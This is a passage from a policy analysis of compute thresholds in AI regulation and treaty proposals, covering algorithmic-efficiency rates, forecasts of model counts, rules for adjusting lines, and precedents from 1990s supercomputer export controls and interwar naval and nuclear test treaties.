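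Even so, the two forecasts were close. Scher forecast that by September 2026 somebody would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, using about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The critic forecast 3 × 10^23 FLOP. These amount to 20-fold and 13-fold progress in a year, although the critic expected the test scores to overstate the real gain. Threefold therefore looks too low for catch-up, and a drafter who needs a working figure could reasonably use tenfold, as long as nothing important depends on its being exact.

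### Two examples at different rates

OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4 with the methods of 2022. At a threefold rate, a developer could match it three years later with:

(2.1 × 10^25) ÷ 3^3 ≈ 8 × 10^23 FLOP

By 2025, training a model as capable as GPT-4 took less than 10^24 FLOP, so a treaty signed that year with a cap at that level, a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute, would have let anyone train one.

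As a second example, if MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP takes effect in two years, then at the threefold annual rate a run at the cap will produce a model as capable as one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. The table repeats both calculations at faster rates. The last column gives the time from Grok 4's release in July 2025 until a run of 10^24 FLOP could match it.

| Yearly rate | FLOP needed to match GPT-4 after three years | What a 10^24 run in two years is worth today | Time to match Grok 4 with 10^24 |
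|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^24 | 5.7 years |
| 6-fold | 1 × 10^23 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.5 years |
| 10-fold | 2 × 10^22 | 10^26 | 2.7 years |
| 20-fold | 3 × 10^21 | 4 × 10^26 | 2.1 years |

At the tenfold rate, a cap set below DeepSeek-V3's training compute would allow a model with more effective compute than GPT-5 by the time the cap took effect. At the twentyfold rate, the compute needed to train a GPT-4-level model falls below 10^22 FLOP, where MIRI's proposed supervision begins, and 16 unmonitored H100s could finish the run in about two days.

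GPT-4 is the first model in Scher's data to score above 20 on the index, and the estimated compute needed to reach that score falls 8.6-fold a year between March 2023 and July 2025. This trend implies that by July 2025 a developer could reach the score with about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, a seventh of MIRI's cap. Epoch AI infers slower progress over a longer period, two- to fivefold a year, by comparing GPT-3 with OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much compute to train but does much better on a broad test of knowledge.

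### A stronger model for a tenth of the compute

In one well-documented case, a later Qwen model from Alibaba overtook one that had a larger training run. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after it, took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP and clearly beats it in the comparison that Scher reproduces. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have allowed Qwen3-30B-A3B while banning the weaker Qwen2.5-72B.

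Part of the newer model's advantage comes from reasoning at length before it answers. Although the newer model is much smaller, it produces so many more tokens that it costs more to run on the tests than the older one. But the two models were very close in ability before post-training, so longer reasoning can't explain the whole saving.

Scher chose this pair because both models were unusually efficient for their time. That makes the comparison fair, but one pair cannot establish a general rate. Other cases also suggest that smaller runs can catch up. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites DeepSeek-V3 as a model that came close to the frontier despite limits on its developer's hardware.

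### What the first training run no longer tells a regulator

The Qwen case involves several techniques that weaken the link between the compute used in a model's first training run and the model's abilities. One is reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for reaching correct answers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved them about as much as using ten times more compute in the first run would have. Counting reinforcement learning towards a model's total compute captures only part of this gain, because it can improve a model far more than the added compute suggests. The main round for DeepSeek-R1 added less than a fifth to V3's compute.

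Training on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, can save even more compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT model with 3% of the training compute. The saving looks larger than it is because most totals leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation helps a small model approach the larger one's performance, but does not by itself produce a model better than the best one developers already have.

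That ceiling doesn't help if a treaty leaves strong models in use, as MIRI's draft does, because every model above the cap could serve as a teacher for models below it. Inspectors who check the training data for supervised runs could refuse runs that use those models' outputs, but nobody would check the data for runs under 10^22 FLOP.

Developers can also use more compute each time a model runs. Tadepalli reports an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can cut running costs roughly tenfold. If the reverse also holds, a developer under a cap could make up for a training run 10 to 100 times too small by using about ten times as much compute on each answer. This is affordable for a few important problems, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software, but much less so for a service with a billion users.

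A training cap does nothing to prevent this. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) suggests that governments might also have to monitor how people use models. It adds that if dangerous results take a lot of compute, only large clusters could produce them, and inspectors would already be watching those.

### Would a cap slow the search for better methods?

Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that a cap might slow progress considerably. They retrained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Combining their results with published estimates for other innovations, they found that the innovations reduced the compute needed at that scale by a factor of less than 100. Ho and colleagues had estimated a factor of 22,000 for 2012 to 2023. But the advantage of the transformer over the design it replaced grew as the models got larger. When Gundlach and colleagues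 extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the total reduction was about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Most of it came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data. Training runs of that size were on trend for notable models in 2023 but far below the largest runs.

If this is right, much of the measured progress came from using a few good ideas at ever larger scale, and that progress would stop once a treaty stopped the growth in scale. Only the gains that do not depend on scale would continue. At Tadepalli's figure of 9% a year, a training run at a 10^24 cap would, after two years, match only what a 1.2 × 10^24 run could achieve when the cap was set.

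A treaty should not rely on such a slow rate. The largest models in these experiments used around 10^18 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude, and the experiments did not test post-training or better data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also offers another explanation for the pattern, which is that researchers may have looked for methods that work well at large scale because compute was growing. Under a cap, they would look for methods that work well at the cap.

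Researchers would not need much compute to develop algorithmic innovations. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100s. MIRI's draft treaty allows 16 H100s without monitoring. Those chips could repeat all the experiments in the original transformer paper, which took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, in under an hour.

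These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at full scale, and the compute behind innovations has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Some ideas also look good in small models but fail in large ones, so researchers who couldn't do large runs would waste more effort on them. Still, Barnett concludes that scarcity could push researchers towards methods suited to small runs, and that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. That seems the safer assumption for a treaty. A cap would probably slow progress at the frontier, where Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to compute, but slow it much less among models just below the cap.

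### Can a research ban hold the rate down?

MIRI proposes restricting the research itself. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an international body would sort sensitive work into controlled research, which governments must monitor, and banned research, which nobody may fund, teach, host or publish. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities. They think thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted work, few enough for inspectors to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services.

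Even an imperfect ban could keep a cap effective for much longer. If a ban had cut progress from tenfold a year to 1.5-fold when xAI released Grok 4, developers would have needed about 15 years to match that model with 10^24 FLOP, compared with under three years without a ban. But if governments had let methods improve tenfold a year for two years before imposing the same ban, developers would have needed only about four more years. Governments cannot make researchers forget what they have learned, and Barnett describes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

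A ban would also leave developers room to improve with methods that already exist. Mertens and colleagues found that some companies got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others, mainly with smaller models. After controlling for company and release date, a model near the top of the range was still 41 times as efficient as one near the bottom. Some of this gap may reflect training for the particular test they used. But if even part of it is real, less efficient developers could make large gains under a ban by copying the best ones. DeepSeek-V3 may also fall well short of the best model that anyone could train with the same 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

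A research ban would be difficult to enforce. Barnett warns that researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that some governments might keep inspectors out of classified programmes. AI that can do research is a bigger problem, because the interviews and whistleblower schemes are all aimed at people. A company could privately use the models that MIRI's draft lets it keep to look for better training methods. A ban would therefore be most useful if it started before AI can do much of the research.

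### How each kind of line loses its meaning

A reporting threshold just above the frontier can still catch the first model with a new ability. But if the compute needed for that ability falls by a factor of ten each year, most of the models that other developers train to match it a year later would fall below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and go unreported. Unless the first model proves harmless, the regulator needs some way to reach these smaller models, such as the European Commission's power to designate them.

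A cap set just above the frontier leaves no margin for more efficient training methods. The slower frontier rate probably applies here, but it compounds. After five years of threefold annual gains, a training run at a cap of 10^26 FLOP could match one that would have needed 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP at the start.

Capping training compute below that of existing models provides a buffer, because developers must first catch up with models that people already use. A 10^24 FLOP cap started about 500 times below Grok 4's training compute, and at the rates in the table above, progress closes that gap in two to six years. Grok 4 may also be easier to match than its training compute suggests, since GPT-5 performed about as well with several times less. Lowering the cap can restore the buffer, but each reduction makes violations harder to detect.

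An estimated danger point becomes out of date fastest, because it has no buffer unless the drafter adds one. The drafter would have to state which year's methods the estimate assumes and lower it every year by a rate that nobody knows well. Over two years, the difference between threefold and twentyfold annual progress changes the estimate by a factor of 44. The 90% range for GPT-4's training compute spans only a factor of about five, so within two years uncertainty about the rate matters much more than secrecy about the reference models. A treaty body could avoid relying on the rate by testing the best models trained just below the line each year and lowering the line if they came close to a dangerous ability.

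## Should the line move as the largest models grow?

Better methods let developers do more below a fixed line, while growing budgets push more models above it. Erben, Negele and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, and found that this growth now comes mainly from using more chips. Epoch AI's newer figure for frontier language models is about fivefold a year.

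At those rates, developers reach a line set at five times the largest existing run in 12 to 14 months. The American line of 10^26 FLOP, nearly five times the estimate for GPT-4, lasted longer. Grok-3 crossed it in February 2025, 23 months after GPT-4's release, using 4.6 times that much compute. Over those 23 months the largest known run grew about 22-fold, or almost exactly fivefold a year. So the average rate seems a fair guide over a couple of years, but because growth comes in jumps, it is little help in predicting the month when somebody will cross a line. Outsiders also can't tell whether the trend held in 2026, since they know of no run larger than Grok 4.

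### A forecast to 2028

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will be above each line by the end of 2028. They fitted their forecast to 296 models from 2017 to 2023 on Epoch AI's list of notable models. A model qualifies for the list if, for example, it cost more than $1 million to train, has over a million monthly users or set a record on a standard test. They left out 2024 because Epoch AI takes some months to add new models.

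Kumar and Manning started from the total compute that the world will use for AI. Past training runs suggested growth of 6.3-fold a year, while Dean's 2024 analysis of chip supply and developers' spending suggested 3.4-fold. They gave Dean's figure three times as much weight and arrived at about 4.1-fold. They assumed that 40% of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that, with the rest going to experiments and to running models for users.

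They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of earlier years. In 2023, about 90% of it went into models within a factor of ten of the largest, and nearly all the rest into models within the next factor of ten. Kumar and Manning ran the simulation 1,000 times, varying the growth rate and varying the largest model's share from 5% to 50%. The table gives the median results, with 90% ranges in brackets.

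| Models counted | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by the end of the year | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by the end of the year | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP, total by the end of the year | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

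On the median figures, developers add 22 models above 10^25 in 2025 and 48 in 2028. A regulator that examines each new model would need more than twice the staff by then. If the line instead stays a factor of ten below the largest run, developers add a steady 14 to 16 models above it each year.

That steadiness comes largely from how Kumar and Manning built the forecast. They measure every model against the largest one and assume that developers split their compute in the same proportions each year. If the largest run takes 15% of a year's training compute, and 90% goes to models at least a tenth as large, the number of such models is about the same whether the total is 10^27 or 10^28 FLOP. The actual counts have varied more, with 7 such models on Epoch AI's list for 2020, 19 for 2021, 16 for 2022 and 11 for 2023. Still, they don't rise year after year, unlike the counts above a fixed line.

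The counts so far roughly fit the forecast. It put 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, when Epoch AI had found 24. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33, which was on course for the forecast range. Four models have outside estimates above 10^26, which is near the bottom of the range for the end of 2025, but secrecy probably hides others.

Kumar and Manning also checked their method against the counts observed from 2020 to 2023, all of which fell inside the 90% range. This is a weak test because they used the same years to build the forecast. They warn that Epoch AI's list leaves out many smaller models, so their medians are probably too low. Their assumption that training takes 40% of compute, which comes from Dean, is also questionable, because an Epoch AI model put the share for 2024 at 90%.

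None of these figures is a count of the models a particular law covers, because some developers will release models only outside Europe or the United States, and some companies will modify an existing model enough to take on legal duties of their own.

### Tying the line to the largest run

Kumar and Manning describe how a moving line could work. Every three months, a regulator would look up the largest existing model. Any model trained over the next three months with at least a tenth of that model's training compute would have to meet the duties.

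With Grok 4 as the reference model, the line would be at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the estimate for GPT-5, so it would cover GPT-5, which the fixed line of 10^26 missed. This advantage could easily disappear, because OpenAI had enough chips by the end of 2025 for a run of 10^27 FLOP. One such run would raise the line to 10^26 and exempt the next model trained with as much compute as GPT-5. The line would also be uncertain if the reference model's compute was uncertain. If Grok 4 used only 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, a new model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B would be over the line, but if Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26, the same model would be under it.

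Erben, Negele and colleagues see further drawbacks. Developers could not plan around a line that depends on someone else's next training run. A leading company could reveal a very large run at a convenient moment and so free its smaller models from their duties. And a line that only follows the growth in compute does not account for better methods.

They suggest following the trend across several frontier models instead of a single run, which would make the line harder to manipulate. But a line that follows a trend can rise too far. If the EU had raised its line four- to fivefold a year from December 2023, the line would now be between 6.4 × 10^26 and 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP, above every model whose compute outsiders have estimated. A regulator would have to check the trend against developers' real figures, which are secret and which it would also need for a line tied to one model.

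### The American line that could rise by itself

The American government once adopted a moving line, in an export rule of January 2025. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required companies to get a licence before sending the parameters of the most advanced closed models abroad. The Bureau wanted time to understand the risks of each generation of models before their parameters spread around the world. The rule did not require a licence for open-weight models.

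The rule applied to models trained with 10^26 operations or more. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's briefing, it exempted any model trained with less compute than the most advanced published model, so the line would rise as developers published larger ones. Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs* (2025) describes the exemption slightly differently, as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best open-weight model. The difference would matter if a company like DeepSeek published an excellent model trained with little compute. Such a model could free many closed models from control under a test of ability, but none under a test of compute.

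On ArentFox Schiff's reading, the floating part would have had no effect at first. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest well-documented open-weight model of the time, used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the line would have stayed at 10^26 until somebody published a model above that level. If somebody had then published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the line would have risen to that level at once. The rule similarly controlled modified open-weight models only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the compute used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher.

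Raising the limit when someone publishes a larger model makes sense for an export rule, because a government gains little by keeping a closed model at home when foreigners can download a better one. In a treaty cap, the same clause would let a single developer in a country outside the treaty loosen the limit for everyone by publishing a large model. Newer methods would also make a model trained at the raised cap more capable than the published one.

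The floating line was never tested in practice. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* reports that the Bureau began to rescind the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau said it would issue a replacement but gave no date.

### Who can change the number?

The other laws and drafts have fixed lines that somebody has to decide to change.

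| Line | Who can change it | What can stop a change |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 10^25 | The European Commission | An objection from the European Parliament or the Council of member states |
| SB 53, 10^26 | The California legislature, after yearly recommendations from a state department | The legislature can ignore the recommendation, and the governor can veto a bill |
| Miotti's treaty, 10^24 | A yearly conference of member states, and later an international agency | There is no voting rule, and a dissatisfied state can leave on six months' notice |
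| MIRI draft, 10^24 | The head of the technical body for 30 days, then the United States and China together | A veto by either country |

Of the procedures already in law, the European one is the most flexible. The Commission has a duty to keep its line up to date and can move it up or down. Under a framework proposed by Erben, Negele and colleagues, the Commission would study the market, decide how many of the most advanced models to cover, and set the line to catch only those. It would also estimate the staff it needs to examine them. The line would leave room for growth until the next review, which means allowing for training runs to double in size if reviews take place every six months. If tests kept finding little risk in the models above the line, the Commission would raise it further.

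Developers can time their training runs around fixed review dates, so Erben, Negele and colleagues lean towards a permanent expert body that watches the field continuously and can act between reviews. The regulator could publish the range in which it expects future lines to fall, to avoid surprising companies in the middle of a training run, which typically takes two to six months.

Legislators often hesitate to give a regulator this much freedom. LawAI names three worries: companies cannot plan if the line may move, an agency may stretch the law to cover things nobody intended, and it may lack the expertise to choose a good number. To prevent overreach, LawAI suggests writing the line's purpose into the law, so that updates could cover only models that are the most advanced in some field or that clearly increase a named risk. A regulator with that mandate could lower the line to catch an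 efficient new model without gaining power over ordinary chatbots. LawAI complains that the final version of SB 1047 had no way to update its scope except to adjust for inflation. SB 53's yearly recommendation is a modest improvement.

Under Miotti's treaty, member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban. Miotti acknowledges in the text that dangerous systems will need less compute over time, and so presumably expected the states to lower the line. The agency proposed in the treaty would later take over adjusting both lines.

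Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could immediately change the training compute thresholds, the limit on unmonitored chips or the list of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it. The technical body would learn from supervised training runs when a change is needed.

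### Up for a reporting duty, down for a cap

Before using these procedures, a regulator has to decide whether the line should keep covering the same number of models or models of the same ability. Keeping the number constant means raising the line about four- to fivefold a year, while keeping the ability constant means lowering it at the rate methods improve, which is at least threefold a year on most estimates. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, the line after two years would be above 1.6 × 10^27 under the first policy and about 1.1 × 10^25 under the second, a gap of more than a hundredfold.

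There is a good case for raising the line for a reporting duty, because reports on models like those already examined add little. Kumar and Manning's figures suggest that a regulator that never raises the line will spend more and more of its time on such models. Erben, Negele and colleagues would lower a line only as a last resort, because that would bring in many old models. They would rather deal with efficient small models by other means, such as designating them individually.

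They mention getting around the problem of old models by adding a condition on the training date. For example, a line at 10^24 FLOP could apply only to models trained after 2026. They worry that this would complicate the law, but it seems simpler than asking a regulator to find every efficient new model by itself.

A cap is different, because raising it allows training runs that were previously illegal. Aguirre raised his proposed cap tenfold between 2024 and 2025, while the largest known run grew about ninefold, so a treaty that raised its cap at the same rate would have restrained almost nobody.

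A cap tied to the frontier can still slow the growth of training runs, however. Suppose the parties set the cap at twice the largest existing run and revise it once a year. The largest run could then at most double each year, instead of growing fivefold. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it could reach 1.6 × 10^28 after five years, compared with 1.6 × 10^30 at the old pace. This could give researchers more time to test each generation, and governments that reject a full stop might accept it. But if the parties revised the cap every three months, developers could double their runs four times a year, and the limit would have no effect. Even with yearly revisions, runs would eventually pass any danger point, and better methods would make that happen sooner.

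So anyone who wants a cap to prevent a particular danger has to keep it fixed or lower it. Either gets harder to enforce over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models what happens after a developer first demonstrates a capability. In its model, the cost of reproducing the capability falls, so more people and organisations find it worth acquiring, and the number who want it increasingly exceeds the number the authorities will tolerate. Each time the parties lower a cap, they therefore face more potential violators than they did the year before.

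### Who would block a lower line?

None of the American or European compute lines has moved since it took effect. Most of the pressure has been to raise them. The Commission raised its line for general-purpose models from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP before adopting it, and companies and the Commission's own outside experts have asked it to raise the 10^25 line. The floating line in the American export rule could only go up.

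This is roughly what one would expect. Lowering a line imposes new costs on particular companies, perhaps for runs they have already planned. Those companies know who they are, but the people a lower line protects don't know that they are the ones protected. Raising a line costs no company anything at first.

In a treaty, governments could offset this by making a falling cap the default. The cap might drop threefold every year unless the parties voted to stop it, so a government would need allies to keep the cap where it is. A state that expected to be outvoted might refuse to sign, or sign and later leave, as Miotti's treaty would allow. The cap would also become too low for inspectors to verify fairly soon. A cap that started at 10^24 FLOP would fall to about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years, which 16 unmonitored H100s could reach in nine days.

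The MIRI draft needs such a schedule less than it seems to, because either the United States or China can lower the cap in practice without the other's consent. Each can formally veto a lower cap, but every run above 10^22 FLOP also needs written approval from both countries' inspectors. If the United States wanted a cap of 3 × 10^23 and China refused to change the text, American inspectors could stop approving larger runs in both countries. Chinese inspectors could do the same if China wanted a lower cap. The governments would probably quarrel over it.

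Neither government has that power over runs below 10^22 FLOP, which need no approval. Both would have to agree to lower the reporting line to bring those runs under supervision, and better methods affect that line as much as the cap. If methods improve threefold each year, then after two years a developer could do with 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP what took 10^22 when the agreement began, and 16 H100s could finish that run in about 20 hours. Even if Washington and Beijing agreed to lower the line that far, their inspectors would be very unlikely to detect runs above it.

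## What happened to earlier limits pegged to existing ships, bombs and computers?

In the 1990s, the US government required a licence to sell computers above a set speed to countries such as Russia and China, because buyers could use them to design nuclear weapons, break codes or hunt submarines. As ordinary computers passed that speed and became too common to track, the government raised the limit nearly a thousandfold between 1994 and 2002.

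The first computer limits, from 1984, were joint US and Japanese controls on exports of about ten of the fastest machines, named in a list. The governments could change the list as computers improved, but they never published their terms, and manufacturers considered the decisions arbitrary. In December 1988 the Commerce Department instead proposed a threshold of 160 million floating-point operations per second. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) identifies this as the theoretical peak speed of the Cray-1. The Cray-1 dated from 1976, so the proposed threshold was already twelve years behind the technology.

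In 1991 the two governments settled on 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). MTOPS resembles FLOP per second but also covers other kinds of arithmetic and adjusts for the length of the numbers.

### The gap between common computers and military uses

The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned Goodman and colleagues to work out where to set the limit. The researchers argued that export controls make sense only if some important military problems require a fast computer, hostile countries have the skills to work on those problems, and sellers and governments can keep such computers away from those countries.

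These conditions put a floor and a ceiling on the limit. The floor is the speed of the fastest computers that hostile countries can already get, by making them or buying models too widespread to control. A limit below the floor burdens sellers without stopping anyone. The ceiling is the lowest speed above the floor that an important military use needs. A limit above the ceiling lets hostile countries buy computers fast enough for that use.

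To find the floor, Goodman and colleagues looked at how many units of a model existed, how small they were, how many dealers sold them and how easily an owner could upgrade one. They assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after its launch, once a market in used machines had developed. To find the ceiling, they asked people who ran American military programmes to name the smallest computer that would do each job.

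In mid-1995 they put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military uses began at about 7,000 and another, which included defence against anti-ship missiles, at about 10,000, so a limit of 6,000 would have covered both. But they expected the floor to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. If they were right, ordinary computers would be powerful enough for the first group of uses within about two years and for the second within five.

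The ceiling could also fall, because better algorithms reduced the computing power a given task needed. New and more demanding uses could keep the policy viable, but if ordinary computers became fast enough for every important use, no useful limit would exist.

In a 1998 update, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer concluded that controls were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past". It was increasingly hard to find a use that was extremely important, within a hostile country's abilities, and impossible without a computer whose export could be controlled.

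### From 195 to 190,000

The table shows how the limit rose. The 1991 and 1994 figures are the speeds at which special safeguards for supercomputers began to apply. The later figures are the speeds above which a civilian buyer in a country such as China or Russia needed a licence. The dates and most of the reasons come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a briefing for Congress, and from Goodman and colleagues.

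| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Reason or occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Agreement with Japan to replace the list of named machines |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Drive to increase exports (the US had wanted 2,000, but Japan objected) |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Findings of Goodman and colleagues |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Rapid technological change |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Rapid technological change |
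| August 2000 | 28,000 | Rapid technological change |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Lack of a meaningful measure, and the spread of linked computers |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Expected arrival of servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors |

Military buyers had a lower limit until August 2000, and friendlier countries had a higher one. When Commerce raised the limits for China and the friendlier countries that year, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) cited "continuing technological advancement in the computer industry", a reason the government could have given for almost any increase.

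The increases followed a real change in the market. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many of them would have needed a licence under the 1996 limit. Supercomputer rules had applied to some manufacturers of desk-side workstations even earlier. When President Clinton visited one of them, Silicon Graphics, in 1993, an employee challenged him about the supercomputer limit.

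The limit grew about 2.4-fold a year from February 1994 to January 2002. A limit that tracked the largest AI training runs, which grow fivefold a year, would rise a thousandfold in a little over four years.

### What the auditors found

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, criticised nearly every increase. Its *Export Controls* (1998) found that Goodman and colleagues had offered no empirical evidence that computers at their floor were uncontrollable. They had suggested, for example, that tracking a model became difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand units. GAO's own enquiries suggested that countries such as China could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign makers without restrictions.

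The two findings conflict less than they appear to. GAO's evidence mainly concerned foreign manufacturers, while Goodman and colleagues were mostly worried about American machines that changed hands after the first sale. But GAO was right that the floor needed better evidence, since the whole framework depends on that floor.

The government also applied the framework inconsistently. In 1996 it set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS, less than half the speed that Goodman and colleagues already considered uncontrollable. Officials could not explain the choice to GAO.

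After the 1996 change, computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Exporters now had to decide for themselves whether a buyer was civilian or military, which was often hard in China. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. Raising a reporting threshold has a similar drawback, because the government stops hearing about most of what falls below it.

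The ceiling was even harder to establish. In a second report in September 1998, GAO said that, except for nuclear weapons, the government had not determined what computer speeds would be militarily useful to particular countries. For nuclear weapons, a Department of Energy study had found that the answer depended heavily on which country had the computer. China would benefit most, especially if a ban on nuclear testing took effect. India and Pakistan could probably make better use of machines at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS after their tests of May 1998, because they now had test data. A country building its first simple bomb needed only a personal computer. No single speed could therefore serve as the danger threshold for every country, and the range useful to India and Pakistan was below the floor.

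Linked computers caused the most serious problem for the limits. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system "ineffective" because it controlled individual machines, while anyone could link many slower ones. People had already built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time. These clusters were harder to run than to build, and a Defense Department analysis in 2001 concluded that they did not match a single fast computer. Even so, the fastest machines that could be controlled were no longer much faster than the fastest that could not.

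In March 2001 GAO found the increase to 85,000 inadequately justified as well. The government based the next increase, to 190,000, on a prediction it gave Congress that ten companies would make servers of that speed widely available by early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reported that only one of the ten, Unisys, was making them that May, and that some had no plans to. Commerce had relied on what the industry told it and had not formally studied foreign supply.

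The law required the president to consider foreign supply, military uses and the effect on national security before raising the limit. In practice, officials concentrated on supply, which was the easiest to document and which the industry was eager to help with. A regulator revising an AI compute limit would be tempted to do the same, because counting the models above the limit is far easier than judging what they might do.

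### A new measure and another rising limit

By 2006 the government had abandoned MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explained that the old formula gave too much weight to arithmetic on short numbers, which ordinary processors used for sound and video. This could overstate those processors' value for scientific work by up to a factor of two.

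The new measure counted only operations on 64-bit numbers and weighted them by type of processor. Vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, had a weight of 0.9, and other processors had a weight of 0.3. The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. An ordinary cluster reached it at a peak of 2.5 trillion operations per second, and a vector machine at about 0.83 trillion. The Bureau chose the limit partly because China already had powerful clusters of its own. It wanted to stop controlling common machines but keep controlling specialised ones.

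In *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), GAO found that the case for the limit under the new measure also fell short of what the law required. In 2023 the limit rose from 29 to 70 trillion weighted operations per second because ordinary servers were approaching it. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the increase to last "a few years" and to leave the number of licence applications unchanged (*Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions*, 2023).

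The 2006 formula suited weapons simulations, which need high-precision numbers. It is little use for measuring AI computing, because developers train models mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, which the formula does not count. A treaty that fixes its counting rule for decades could become equally irrelevant if developers change how they do arithmetic.

### Battleships in 1922

The three arms treaties that Scher and colleagues cite as precedents for their compute caps dealt with weapons that changed more slowly. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a limit below the existing maximum, because it made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. The treaty did limit fleets to less than their existing size, but its limit on the size of each ship was close to the existing maximum.

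The treaty limited new battleships and battlecruisers to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. Britain's *Hood*, at about 41,000 tons, was the only such ship in service over the size limit, and Britain kept it. The American and Japanese navies already had battleships with 16-inch guns, the largest on any battleship at the time. The size limit therefore mainly stopped the next generation, including six American battleships of about 43,000 tons that were already under construction.

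Other parts of the treaty required the scrapping. They capped each country's total tonnage and included a table naming the ships to scrap, as a note to *Article IV* mentions. An AI treaty could similarly name the models that owners must delete, although open-weight models, unlike battleships, can be copied by anyone.

The negotiators also had to decide which ships counted as existing. The Americans wanted Japan to scrap the *Mutsu* as unfinished, but Japan insisted that it was complete. Japan kept the ship, and in return the United States finished two similar ones and Britain built two new ones. An AI treaty that lets owners keep existing models would lead to the same argument about any training run that was nearly finished when talks began.

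Competition then moved to cruisers, which the treaty limited to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but not in number. The naval powers built many cruisers at that limit, and some Italian and Japanese ones secretly exceeded it. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. The next year Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. The size limit on battleships had held for well over a decade, far longer than any American computer limit lasted in the 1990s.

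### Nuclear tests in 1974

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. An earlier treaty had banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The largest American underground test, in 1971, yielded almost 5 megatons, more than thirty times the new limit. Most tests were much smaller, so the two countries could continue the bulk of their programmes. Scher and colleagues say the limit hindered the development of larger warheads "at least somewhat", which seems fair.

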